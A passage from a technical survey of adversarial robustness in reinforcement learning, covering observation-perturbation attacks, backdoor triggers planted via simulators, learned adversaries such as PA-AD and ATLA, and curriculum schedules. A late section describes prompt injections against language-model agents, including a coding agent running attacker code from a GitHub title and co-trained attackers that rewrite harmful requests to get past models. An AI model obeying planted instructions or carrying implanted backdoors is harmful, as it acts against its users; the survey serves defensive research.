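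In the general version, X is the true set of transition probabilities, drawn at random from a known list, and Y is the set that the agent observes in training. The attacker chooses the probability of each Y given X to minimise the mutual information I(X; Y), the number of bits that Y reveals about X, while keeping the expected distortion, a measure of how much Y differs from X, within a limit. Lu and colleagues call this a rate-distortion attack, after the branch of information theory that studies such trade-offs.

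They prove a lower bound on the agent's regret R, its expected loss of value compared with the best policy for the true X:

R ≥ g · P

H(P) + P · log₂|Ω| ≥ H(X) − I(X; Y)

P is the chance that the best possible guess at X from Y is wrong, |Ω| is the number of possibilities on the list, and H measures uncertainty in bits. The constant g, written ε in the paper, is the least the agent can lose by following any policy other than the best one. With the two equally likely kinds of controls, Y gives no information about X and P is 1/2, so the regret is at least g/2. The second inequality alone guarantees only that P is at least about 0.23.

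The simplest way to carry out the attack on a small task is to shuffle the state labels. With three states there are six possible orders, and the attacker picks one at random and applies it to every observation throughout training. This requires no gradients, no access to the agent's weights and no knowledge of which actions are good, so it works equally well at any stage of learning.

#### What "invincible" assumes

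The proof requires each X on the list to have a different best policy, and every other policy to be worse by more than g. If one policy works well whichever X is true, hiding the true X does the agent little harm. The agent must also stop learning before the observations become true again, or it could discover its mistake from experience.

Rewards can also let an agent undo the relabelling, which changes the states in the agent's record but not the rewards. In Lu and colleagues' three-state test, the rewards run from 1.0 to 1.3 in one state, 2.0 to 2.3 in the next and 3.0 to 3.3 in the last. An agent that has these ranges can tell from each reward which state it was really in. This doesn't work in the mirrored catching game, because a catch earns a reward of +1 on either side of the screen.

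The changes are also large. Relabelling replaces the whole observation. In CartPole, where the observation is four continuous numbers, Lu and colleagues tossed a coin to decide whether to add a constant (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3) throughout a DQN's training. The third number is the pole's angle in radians, and the task ends once the pole tilts by about 0.21, so the attack shifts the angle by more than the largest tilt the task allows.

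The headline figure is a regret of 3.84, or 44.3% of the value that the agent could otherwise have obtained. It was calculated for another three-state problem, with two equally likely sets of transition probabilities and an attack that reveals nothing about which set is true. The agent's best response was a compromise that matched neither of the two ideal policies. The attacker changed the transition probabilities directly, both in this problem and in a test with tabular Q-learning on a 12-cell grid. On the grid, random changes caused more regret than a fixed change that the agent could reverse. The attacker altered observations in only two of the four tests, CartPole and the one with shuffled states.

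### Attacks that depend on a trigger

Backdoor attacks make an agent misbehave when it sees a particular pattern, called the trigger. They usually require control over more than the observations. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) added the trigger to as little as 0.025% of an Atari agent's training states, but they also changed the corresponding rewards. Recent attacks need less access. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious simulator can implant a backdoor without seeing or altering any rewards, and that the resulting behaviour carries over to physical robots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports a successful attack on a real TurtleBot3 that altered only part of what the robot observed. Defences have lagged behind these attacks. Kiourti and colleagues found that methods designed for classifiers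 mostly failed on agents, and Rathbun and colleagues point out that several later defences need clean training data, which a developer with a compromised simulator doesn't have. They recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect. Other defences try to detect the trigger once the agent is in use. *PolicyGuard* (2026) checks individual steps, whereas the earlier defence SHINE has to wait for the end of an episode. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses Monte Carlo planning, which simulates possible futures before the agent acts.

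## Training an adversary alongside the agent

An attacker that plans several steps ahead can do more harm than one that considers only the agent's next action, sometimes by letting the agent make a good move first.

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a junction. Turning off there ends the trip with a reward of 5. Going straight on leads to a second junction, where turning left earns 10 and turning right earns 0. A trained robot goes straight on, then turns left. Now suppose an attacker can switch the robot's choice at either junction by altering what it observes. An untargeted attack makes the robot turn off at the first junction. So does an attack that aims for the lowest-valued action, because turning off is worth 5 and going straight on is worth 10. The robot still earns 5 in both cases. An attacker that plans ahead leaves the first observation unchanged and makes the robot turn right at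 the second junction, where it earns nothing.

The one-step attacks go wrong because the value of 10 is correct only if the robot chooses well at the second junction. With an attacker waiting there, going straight on is worth 0. Sun and colleagues used small examples of this kind to prove that four types of one-step attack can miss the strongest attack, even when each finds the best perturbation for its own loss. The four types are untargeted attacks, attacks on the worst action, attacks that minimise the expected value, and MAD.

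### The state-adversarial decision process

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state, a reward R and a discount factor γ. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* adds B(s), the set of observations that an adversary may show the agent in state s, such as everything within ε of s. The result is a state-adversarial MDP. It assumes that the agent would normally see the whole state, so s stands for both the true state and the clean observation. Each step runs as follows:

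1. The environment is in state s.
2. The adversary picks an observation s̃ from B(s).
3. The agent sees only s̃ and takes action a with probability π(a | s̃).
4. The environment pays a reward and moves to s′. Both depend on the true state s and the action a.

If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its state is s, its "action" is the choice of s̃, and it receives −r whenever the agent earns r. The agent is now just part of the environment. Its expected return under the best adversary satisfies

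V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | s̃) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for V leads to the correct values. For the delivery robot, with no discounting, V at the second junction is the lower of 10 and 0. At the first junction it is the lower of 5 and 0, so the best attack leaves the robot with a return of 0.

Because the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP, an optimal adversary exists under the usual conditions. It doesn't need randomness or a memory of earlier steps, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it.

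### Why the agent may have no best policy

The agent has no such guarantee. The paper shows this with a game of three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on".

| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving on | Next state after moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 1 | S2 |
| S2 | 1 | 0 | S3 |
| S3 | 1 | 0 | S1 |

Without an adversary, the best policy leaves S1 and stays in S2 or S3, which earns a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, that gives a return of 100. Suppose an adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. It shows S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so the agent always takes the wrong action.

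| Policy | Return from S1 | Return from S2 | Return from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last three policies ignore the observation, so the adversary can't affect them. To earn 100 from S2, the agent must stay whatever it sees. If some observation sometimes made it move, the adversary would show it that observation. But an agent that always stays earns 0 from S1, where tossing a coin earns 50, so no policy is best from every starting state. A developer who knows where the agent will start can still rank policies by their return from that state.

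This result covers only agents that react to the current observation. The attack doesn't change the rewards, so an agent that remembers its last reward can do much better. It stays at first, and if it gets no reward, it moves on once and then stays for good. This strategy earns 99 from S1 and 100 from the other two states, whatever the adversary shows.

### Learning the perturbations

In a large task, nobody can calculate V exactly, but an adversary can learn by trial and error. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a network that takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation. The program clips the perturbation to the budget, and the agent acts on the perturbed state. PPO then updates the adversary, using the negative of the agent's reward as the adversary's reward. Training the adversary requires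 running the agent, but not access to its weights or gradients.

An Atari adversary of this kind would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step. Sun and colleagues split the job in two in their attack, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD). A learned "director" decides how the agent's behaviour should change, and an "actor", which involves no learning, computes the perturbation. Against a greedy DQN, one step goes like this:

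1. The director sees the true state and names a target action.
2. The actor takes one gradient-sign step through the agent's network to raise the probability of that action above all the others.
3. The agent acts on the perturbed observation.
4. The director receives the negative of the agent's reward and learns from it.

The director now chooses among at most 18 actions. In the worked example, it would learn to choose "left", since "stay" cannot be achieved, and would learn from later rewards whether going left does any harm.

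When the agent samples its actions from a distribution, the director outputs a direction in which to shift the probabilities. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director only has to find that direction. The proof assumes that the actor solves its part exactly, which a single gradient-sign step may not do. For robots, the director outputs a target torque, and the actor brings the agent's output as close to it as possible.

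The table gives average rewards for PPO agents on four simulated robots. Robust Sarsa, which uses a separately trained critic, was the strongest earlier attack.

| Robot | Inputs | ε | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
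| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The Robust Sarsa attack mostly stopped the Ant and HalfCheetah from moving, while the learned adversaries made them run backwards, which earns a negative reward. PA-AD had its largest advantage on Ant, which has the most inputs, but the simpler adversary did more damage on HalfCheetah.

The simpler adversary barely worked on Atari. Sun and colleagues trained both kinds of adversary against the same DQNs, with the same budgets as in their comparison of one-step attacks.

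| Game | No attack | Best one-step attack | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

These attacks take a lot of training. Each Atari adversary trained on 5 million frames, nearly as many as the 6 million the DQN needed. On the robots, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each agent and reported the strongest. PA-AD also needs the agent's gradients, so an attacker without the agent's weights would have to use the simpler adversary or attack through a replica of the agent.

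### Freeze, train, swap

Zhang and colleagues trained agent and adversary together in a method they call alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA):

1. Start with an untrained agent and an untrained adversary.
2. Freeze the adversary. The agent plays a batch of steps on perturbed observations, and PPO updates the agent.
3. Freeze the agent. The adversary perturbs a new batch of steps, and PPO updates the adversary.
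4. Go back to step 2.

Each side got one update per turn in all their experiments, and they did not test other ratios.

While the adversary is frozen, the agent has a partially observable problem, because several true states may produce the same observation. The agent's history can help it tell these states apart. On a small grid with traps, an adversary that could shift the observed position by one cell repeatedly led the best ordinary policy into a trap. A policy with eight internal memory states earned almost the full reward against the same adversary. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained agents with an LSTM, a network with memory.

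They then tested every agent under six attacks, including a new adversary trained against that agent. The table gives each agent's lowest average reward across the six attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Ordinary PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| Training under a one-step critic attack | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
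| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Training under the one-step attack of Pattanaik and colleagues left two of the four robots less robust than training without an attack. Giving the agent memory didn't help much without an adversary to train against. The smoothness penalty, which discourages the policy from reacting strongly to small changes in the observation, mattered most on Ant, where an agent trained with the penalty but without ATLA scored 2,511.

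Each figure comes from the agent of median robustness among 21 trained with that method, so it doesn't reflect a lucky run. But the agents were less robust than they seemed. When Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to attack agents trained by the method in the last row, the rewards fell to 1,232, 1,224, 2,576 and 220. Agents trained in alternation with PA-AD instead had lowest rewards of 1,529, 2,248, 3,840 and 2,986 across five attacks. On Hopper, this agent did slightly worse against the simpler adversary than the ATLA agent did (1,529 to 1,772), perhaps because it had trained against a different adversary.

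ATLA ran for 5 million steps on the three smaller robots, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, and both ran for 10 million on Ant.

### Does a learned adversary need a good agent?

A learned adversary is scored on the rewards the agent actually earns, so it doesn't depend on the greedy action being good or the critic being accurate. Because it can also leave the observation unchanged, the best adversary never helps the agent on average, however poor the policy is. In the earlier case where FGSM pushed the agent from a bad action to the best one, a learned adversary that tried the same perturbation would lose reward and learn to leave that observation unchanged.

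Unlike the best adversary, one that is still learning can easily help the agent by mistake. A weak agent also gives the adversary little to learn from. In Pong, an agent early in training loses nearly every point and scores close to −21 whatever the adversary does, so the adversary can't learn which perturbations matter until the agent starts to win points.

Once the agent improves, its greedy actions keep changing, so the adversary's experience goes out of date. An adversary that outputs the perturbation directly has to relearn how to change the agent's actions. PA-AD should be less affected, because its actor computes a new gradient through the current network at every step. Only the director's learned estimate of which actions do harm can go out of date, and which actions do harm depends more on the game than on the agent's weights.

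Starting both sides untrained may make early training easier for the agent. Sun and colleagues observed that the simpler adversary at first does about as much harm as random noise, so the agent faces weak attacks while it is weak and stronger ones as both sides learn. Zhang and colleagues report that training converged reliably on all four robots, although some agents needed a stronger incentive to explore. PA-AD is harsher at the start because, from the first step, its actor pushes the agent's behaviour as far as it can, which makes the untrained attack resemble MAD. A developer hardening an agent from scratch might therefore start with a small budget and raise it gradually, though neither paper tests this.

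### Going round in circles

Training the agent and the adversary in turns can lead to a cycle in which each learns to beat the other's latest strategy but neither makes lasting progress. For example, suppose the adversary in the catching game is allowed to mirror the screen. The agent learns to reverse its moves, so the adversary stops mirroring. The agent then moves the wrong way until it unlearns the reversal, and the adversary starts mirroring again.

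Zhang and colleagues tested some of their agents at intervals during training under the Robust Sarsa attack.

| Share of training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, attacked | 716 | 631 | 1,089 | 3,181 | 2,244 |
| Walker2d, attacked | 882 | 1,744 | 739 | 2,550 | 3,239 |
| Walker2d, clean | 989 | 3,506 | 2,203 | 3,803 | 3,842 |

Robustness rose overall but sometimes fell sharply. The figures don't establish that cycling caused these drops, because they cover one agent per robot, and when the Walker became less robust, its clean reward fell too, which could be ordinary instability in PPO. Whatever the cause, the last version of an agent may not be the best one, which is a good reason for a developer to save several versions and test each.

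One way to prevent cycling is to stop the adversary from adapting. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) computes FGSM or PGD perturbations against a frozen, pre-trained copy of the policy and applies them to a fraction of each training batch. The agent then trains against a fixed opponent, but that opponent can't adapt to weaknesses the agent develops later. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes another approach, which updates the two sides at different speeds. The slower side then faces an opponent that has nearly finished adapting to it, which makes convergence easier to ensure. A developer can also keep old adversaries and train against a random mixture of them to help the agent stay robust to earlier attacks.

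### Agents that become too cautious

An agent trained against an adversary may perform less well when nobody attacks it. The most robust ATLA agents earned 13% less clean reward than ordinary PPO agents on HalfCheetah, 14% less on Walker2d and 6% less on Ant, but 4% more on Hopper.

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* examines an agent designed to be cautious. The agent keeps a list of the possible true states, given everything it has seen and done. After each observation, it removes the states that could not have produced that observation, and after each action, it works out which states the remaining ones could lead to. It takes the action whose lowest value across the listed states is highest.

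In tests on two grid tasks and CartPole, most of the robustness came from using this rule when acting. Agents that trained under attack but then acted greedily did about as well under attack as ordinary Q-learning agents. On the simpler grid, the cautious rule hurt performance when there was no attack, because the list rarely shrank to a single state and the agent kept guarding against attacks. The experiments also gave the agent the environment's exact dynamics, which a developer may not have.

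Another possible remedy is to limit the adversary. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training against attacks that preserve reward instead of purely worst-case ones. This also addresses a problem early in training, when an overly strong adversary can leave the agent with no way to earn the reward it needs to learn.

### Attackers with a memory

The adversaries above choose each perturbation using only the current state. AAT, the attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also takes earlier perturbations into account. It uses a transformer whose inputs include the states, actions and perturbations of the last 5, 10 and 20 steps, and an estimate of how much harm a perturbation can do in the current state. The transformer learns from recordings of earlier attacks and produces each perturbation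 in a single pass.

He and colleagues tested AAT on agents that had finished training. The table gives Breakout scores when the attacker had full access to the agent.

| Agent | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | Best earlier attack | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 46 | 6 | 7 |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 54 | 9 | 8 |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 48 | 25 | 6 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 66 | 34 | 7 |

AAT also reduced the Pong score of an adversarially trained DQN from 18 to −10, while PA-AD reduced it to −5 and FGSM only to 16. AAT took 1.6 milliseconds per perturbation in Pong, compared with 5.3 for FGSM. In a football simulation, gradient attacks often made the player lose the ball, whereas AAT tended to make the player pass to an opponent, which gave the other team chances to score.

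The advantage is less clear than it appears from the Breakout figures. He and colleagues report an average improvement of about 3% over earlier reward-based attacks across their experiments. PA-AD did worse than FGSM in their Breakout tests, but Sun and colleagues found the opposite with another agent on the same game, so these rankings depend heavily on the set-up. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the advantage, because the best adversary needs no memory against a fixed agent that reacts only to its current observation. Any benefit must come from agents that remember earlier observations, or from the transformer being easier to train.

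AAT is poorly suited to an agent that is still learning, because it depends on recordings of effective attacks. On Seaquest, it cut the DQN's score from 2,385 to 360 after learning from attacks that had removed more than 80% of the reward, but only to 2,326 after learning from random attacks. He et al. used 20,000 recorded episodes in each case, and an agent in training would change while a developer collected that many.

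### Language-model agents

A language-model agent observes text, such as web pages, emails and tool outputs. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that text. *SecPO* (2026) cites a coding agent that read a specially written GitHub title and ran the attacker's code.

Several recent projects train an attacker together with the model it attacks. In *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), the attacker writes whole tasks for a tool-using agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' outputs. The attacker first learns from example attacks, and then both sides train by reinforcement learning. As in ATLA, the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, here averaged over several attempts at the task. *MAGIC* (2026) uses the same procedure of freezing one side while the other trains, then swapping them. Its attacker rewrites harmful requests to get them past the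 other model. *CoER* (2026) also trains the two sides against each other, to defend against injections hidden in the material an agent reads.

Text has no natural equivalent of ε, since an attacker can write anything. The simplest defence is to refuse everything, which is the language-model version of an overly cautious agent. To counter this, *MAGIC* makes half of the training requests harmless, and *AgentSafeEvo* rewards the agent for usefulness as well as safety. With the second approach, if the attacker gains whenever the agent is less useful, it may earn reward by writing tasks that no agent could complete, which would teach the agent nothing about security.

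*SecPO* changes what the agent learns from each attack. It predicts how an ideal model would respond to text containing an injection and trains the agent to respond the same way. The trained agent also resisted injections hidden in images, which its training had not covered.

All these projects start from an already competent language model, so they largely avoid the problem of attacking a policy that has not yet learned its task.

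## Deciding when and how often to perturb

The language-model projects begin with a competent model, and most work on other agents does the same. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, from November 2026, still trains its agents on clean observations first, then fine-tunes them under attack. A developer has to choose when to start fine-tuning, what share of steps to perturb and how fast to raise the perturbation budget.

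### When to start

The exploration rate is a convenient signal for when to start perturbing observations, because the developer knows its schedule in advance, but it can fall well before the policy is good. The clean return, which is the return in separate episodes without attacks, is a better guide to whether the greedy action is good.

An attack also takes time to reach full strength, because the replay buffer is full of clean transitions when it begins. If the buffer holds B transitions and the attacker perturbs a share p of the steps, the perturbed share of the buffer after t steps is

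p · t / B

until it levels off at p. Behzadan and Hsu saw this delay on CartPole with a buffer of 50,000. Agents attacked on 80% or 100% of steps still had some high scores at first, and these disappeared about 50,000 steps after the attack began, once it had overwritten the whole buffer. A test at 80% that stopped after 10,000 steps would have measured an agent whose buffer was only 16% perturbed.

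### What share of steps to perturb

The main evidence is Behzadan and Munir's December 2017 experiment, which used FGSM with ε = 0.004 (about one grey level) against trained Pong and Breakout agents.

| Attack probability | During training | Afterwards, on clean frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.4 | Return falls steadily to a low point, then recovers | Almost as good as an unattacked agent |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | No recovery by the end of the experiment | Much worse |

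The agents that recovered also did better than the unattacked agent when every test frame was perturbed.

Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the buffer holds enough perturbed transitions for the random training batches to represent them properly. That could explain the low point but not the failures, since an agent attacked at 0.8 collects perturbed transitions faster than one attacked at 0.4. A shortage of clean transitions may matter at the higher rates.

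Behzadan and Munir repeated the experiment with NoisyNet, which explores by adding learned amounts of noise to the network's weights instead of taking random actions. At attack probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the epsilon-greedy agents lost less of their return, but the NoisyNet agents reached their low point and recovered sooner. The epsilon-greedy agents also did better under constant attack at test time. Behzadan and Munir suggest that these agents saw a wider variety of perturbed observations because they recovered more slowly.

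Another study by Behzadan and Munir, which their 2018 survey summarises, found the opposite. NoisyNet agents resisted attacks much better than epsilon-greedy ones, both during and after training. The training-time attack in that study was black-box, with perturbations computed on a replica. Noise in the weights may make such perturbations transfer less well, an advantage that disappears when the attacker has the agent's actual weights.

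#### The argument for a limit of one half

Behzadan and Hsu offer a theoretical reason for the gap between 0.4 and 0.8. Take all the transitions in the buffer that begin with a particular observation x. In some of them x was the true observation. In the others the agent was somewhere else and the attacker made it look like x, so the reward and next observation belong to a different situation. If q is the perturbed share, the average training target at x is

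(1 − q) · (true target) + q · (false target)

The attack therefore biases the target by q times the difference between the two. Behzadan and Hsu argue that this bias shrinks over time only if the chance of drawing a clean transition keeps rising. For an untargeted attacker and uniform sampling from the buffer, they reduce this condition to p < 0.5, meaning that clean transitions must be more likely than attacks.

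The last step is doubtful. Under a constant attack, the clean share of the buffer starts at 1, falls to 1 − p and stays there, even at the probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 from which agents recovered. Requiring p to be below 0.5 only ensures that clean transitions are in the majority, and the bias grows smoothly with q, with no jump at one half.

A threshold can still appear in the agent's choice of action. As an illustration, suppose that "right" is truly better than "left" at x by an amount g, and that the false transitions make "left" look better by h. The averaged values favour "right" only if

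q < g / (g + h)

When the ball is about to land in the catching game, a wrong move lowers the reward by 2 in either situation, so g = h = 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If g is 0.5 and h is 2, the threshold is 0.2, and if g is 2 and h is 0.5, it is 0.8. The limit should therefore differ between games, and even between observations in the same game.

Behzadan and Hsu also assume that every attack succeeds. If 85% succeed and the rest do no harm, successful attacks don't reach one half until p is about 0.59. Their other assumption, uniform sampling, can overstate the p required. Many DQNs use prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large errors more often, and perturbed transitions probably have larger errors. If the agent draws them twice as often as clean ones, they fill half of each batch when p is only one third. Behzadan and Hsu list prioritised replay among the settings for the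 exploration experiments in the same paper.

The CartPole runs used the same four probabilities as the Atari experiments and gave the same result, with quick recovery at 0.2 and 0.4 and none at 0.8 and 1.0. Neither study tested a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, so the limit for recovery could be 0.5, but 0.45 or 0.75 would fit the results equally well.

Some agents can learn even when every observation is perturbed. Kos and Song's Pong agent learned to play well again with FGSM applied to every frame, at an ε of 0.001 or 0.005. It used A3C, which has no replay buffer. The fine-tuning in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* also perturbs every step, but computes its updates from the true states. It is unclear exactly how often observations can be perturbed before learning fails, but the limit seems specific to DQNs that store the perturbed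 observations.

### Choosing the moments

Perturbing steps at random wastes many perturbations on moments that don't matter. Kos and Song compared two attacks on their trained Pong agent, both with ε = 0.001 and roughly the same number of perturbations per episode.

| Timing | Perturbations per episode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every tenth frame | About 125 | Not particularly effective |
| Only when the estimated value of the clean frame exceeds 1.4 | About 120 | Very effective |

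The attacker aims to perturb observations when the agent is close to earning a reward. Attacking every tenth frame probably failed because the nine clean frames in between gave the agent time to correct its move. When Kos and Song reused the last perturbation on those frames, the attack was fully effective.

Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey lists this work under training-time attacks, although it notes that the agent had already reached optimal performance. The timing experiments measured damage to an agent that had finished learning. Only the retraining experiment trained the agent on perturbed frames, and it perturbed every frame. These experiments therefore don't show that value-guided timing disrupts or improves learning.

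#### When the value estimate is poor

A fixed threshold such as 1.4 can keep the attack from firing early in training. An untrained network's value estimates are usually close to zero, and they soon turn negative as a weak Pong agent learns to expect losses. A developer might welcome this as an automatic late start, but could also mistake the unattacked agent for one that resists the attack. If the network overestimates its values, as DQNs often do, the attack could instead fire on nearly every frame.

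Perturbing the frames in the top 10% of recent estimates keeps the number of attacks constant, but if the estimates rank the frames wrongly, the timing is no better than random. A developer can check the ranking by comparing the estimates with the returns the agent later earns in clean episodes. The estimates can pass this check even if the policy is bad.

Even an accurate value estimate can lead an attacker to perturb at the wrong moments. In Pong, the estimate should be highest just after the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, when nothing the agent does can change the outcome. Lin and colleagues, whose work Behzadan and Munir review, attacked when the gap between the agent's best and worst actions was large, measured by the actions' values or the agent's preferences. Against trained DQN and A3C agents on Atari, perturbing 25% of the observations in this way did as much damage as perturbing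 all of them. The gap is a better measure of how much a decision matters, but it requires the network to be accurate about its worst action as well as its best.

#### Adversarially guided exploration

Behzadan and Hsu raise a similar objection to adversarial training, which usually perturbs every state with equal probability and so wastes experience on states where a mistake costs little. Their answer is the exploration rule that favours low-valued actions, which they call adversarially guided exploration. It draws exploratory actions with probability

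exp([max Q − Q(x, a)]/e) / Σ_b exp([max Q − Q(x, b)]/e)

where max Q is the highest value at x. This term cancels out, leaving Boltzmann exploration with the signs of the values reversed. The exploration rate e acts as the temperature. In the worked example, the weight on "stay" rises from 43% when e = 1 to 97% when e = 0.1. Exploration thus starts out nearly uniform and turns into deliberate practice at recovering from the worst move, by which time the network should know which move that is.

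The adversary in the CartPole test was a second DQN that learned when to attack, with a penalty of 1 for each perturbation. Against the ordinary epsilon-greedy agent, this adversary converged after about 90,000 training steps. Against the agent trained with the new rule, it hadn't converged after 100,000 steps, and it used more perturbations but did less damage. CartPole has only two actions, so the worst action is always the non-greedy one, and the rule may work less well when the network has to rank many actions.

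### Raising the budget

A developer can start training with a small perturbation budget ε and raise it over time. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several budget schedules for changes to an environment's dynamics, including a linear increase from zero, a budget drawn at random, and a budget that rises only when the agent's estimated worst-case value stops improving. The same schedules can be applied to observations. A linear increase doesn't depend on the agent's performance, and a value that has stopped improving can mean either that the agent has learned to handle the current budget or that it is stuck.

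#### Repeating and skipping steps

Raising ε at regular intervals can fail badly, as Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, found with DQNs on Atari. Their remedy works as follows:

1. Start from an agent that already withstands a small budget, here 3/255.
2. Train it for 4.5 million frames while ε rises gradually to the next step, 1/255 higher.
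3. Repeat that training several times from the same starting weights. Keep the agent with the best score, defined as its clean return plus its average return under attack at the new budget and the one before.
4. Test the winner at larger budgets. If its clean and attacked returns are both high enough, skip the budgets that it already withstands.

In Pong, both returns had to reach 20 out of a possible 21. In RoadRunner, the clean return had to reach 40,000 but the attacked return only 12,000. Wu and Vorobeychik found it essential to count the clean return in the score, because agents that played well without attacks were more stable in later steps.

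The table gives the lowest average return across several attacks, for the median of three complete experiments.

| Game and test budget | Fixed ε | Rising ε, one run per step | Rising ε, best of several runs | With skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 10/255 | 9.9 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, 25/255 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
| Freeway, 20/255 | 0 | 0 | 17.4 | 20.8 |
| BankHeist, 15/255 | 0 | 0 | 250.5 | 586.5 |

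The simple rising schedule helped at moderate budgets, but performance then collapsed. The table shows its best agent from during training because the final one performed extremely poorly.

Repeating every step took 66 training runs in Pong, or about 300 million frames. Skipping reduced this to about 19 runs. It halved the total over four games, although in BankHeist the number fell only from 60 runs to about 42. The simple schedule needed about 25 runs to reach the same budget in Pong, so extra training alone can't explain the advantage over it. However, the simple schedule began with an ordinary DQN, while the other two began with one that RADIAL, an earlier method, had already hardened. Some of the gap may come from this difference.

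A curriculum isn't always necessary. Wu and Vorobeychik also trained PPO agents on two games with randomly generated levels. In FruitBot, training at one fixed budget did about as well as the curriculum at 20/255, with average returns of 24.4 and 24.2 on the training levels. In Jumper at 40/255, the curriculum agents scored between 6.0 and 7.8, while agents trained at that budget throughout scored 3.5 to 4.0. Because of skipping, the Jumper curriculum took only about four training runs.

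#### Keeping the value estimates steady

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, trained a simulated drone to reach a destination while avoiding moving obstacles. They started with an agent trained to withstand interference with its actions, then raised the perturbation budget ε on its observations from 2.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.25. At each step, they adjusted the critic to keep the distribution of its learning errors close to that of the previous step, which is meant to prevent the agent from forgetting what it learned at smaller budgets.

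They kept the version from ε = 4.0, although training continued to 5.0. They tested it with an attack that the drone hadn't met in training, a false satellite signal that shifted its estimated position by a constant amount. The drone reached its destination within 500 steps in about 99% to 100% of missions, against 20% to 24% for the best of the other robust agents. An agent with no robustness training did better than several of those robust agents, which suggests that training against one kind of disturbance can make an agent perform worse under another. The success rate doesn't count near misses with obstacles. The other agents also differed from this one in more than their budget schedule, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of raising ε gradually.

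#### A different budget for each state

A single perturbation budget can be too small in some states and too large in others. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can recover from losing almost all of its observation, but on the bridge the same perturbation makes crossing impossible, however long the agent trains.

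The method therefore chooses the largest perturbation in each state that still leaves a fraction α of the reward at stake within reach:

value under attack ≥ (1 − α) · (value at the full budget) + α · (value with no attack)

If the clean value is 100, the value at the full budget is 20 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave the agent with a value of at least 68. A critic that takes the perturbation size as an extra input supplies these values. It has to keep learning alongside the agent, because if it falls behind, the attacks can shrink to zero or jump to the maximum, and the agent may forget how to perform the task.

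In tests on a simulated running robot that had already learned to run, α = 0.6 gave the best results. That agent earned more reward than agents trained with a constant or random budget, both without attacks and at every attack budget tested. Agents trained at a constant budget were robust mainly at that budget, but Kos and Song found that retraining a Pong agent at one ε also protected it against much larger and smaller ones, so a developer shouldn't count on either outcome. The critic's estimates are also likely to be poor early in training, which these experiments didn't test because every agent had been trained beforehand.

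### An example schedule

The schedule below ties the attack to the exploration rate and the clean return. It is an illustration with invented results, not a tested recipe. Let u be the agent's progress, from 0 for the return of a random policy to 1 for the return the developer is aiming for. The share of steps to perturb is

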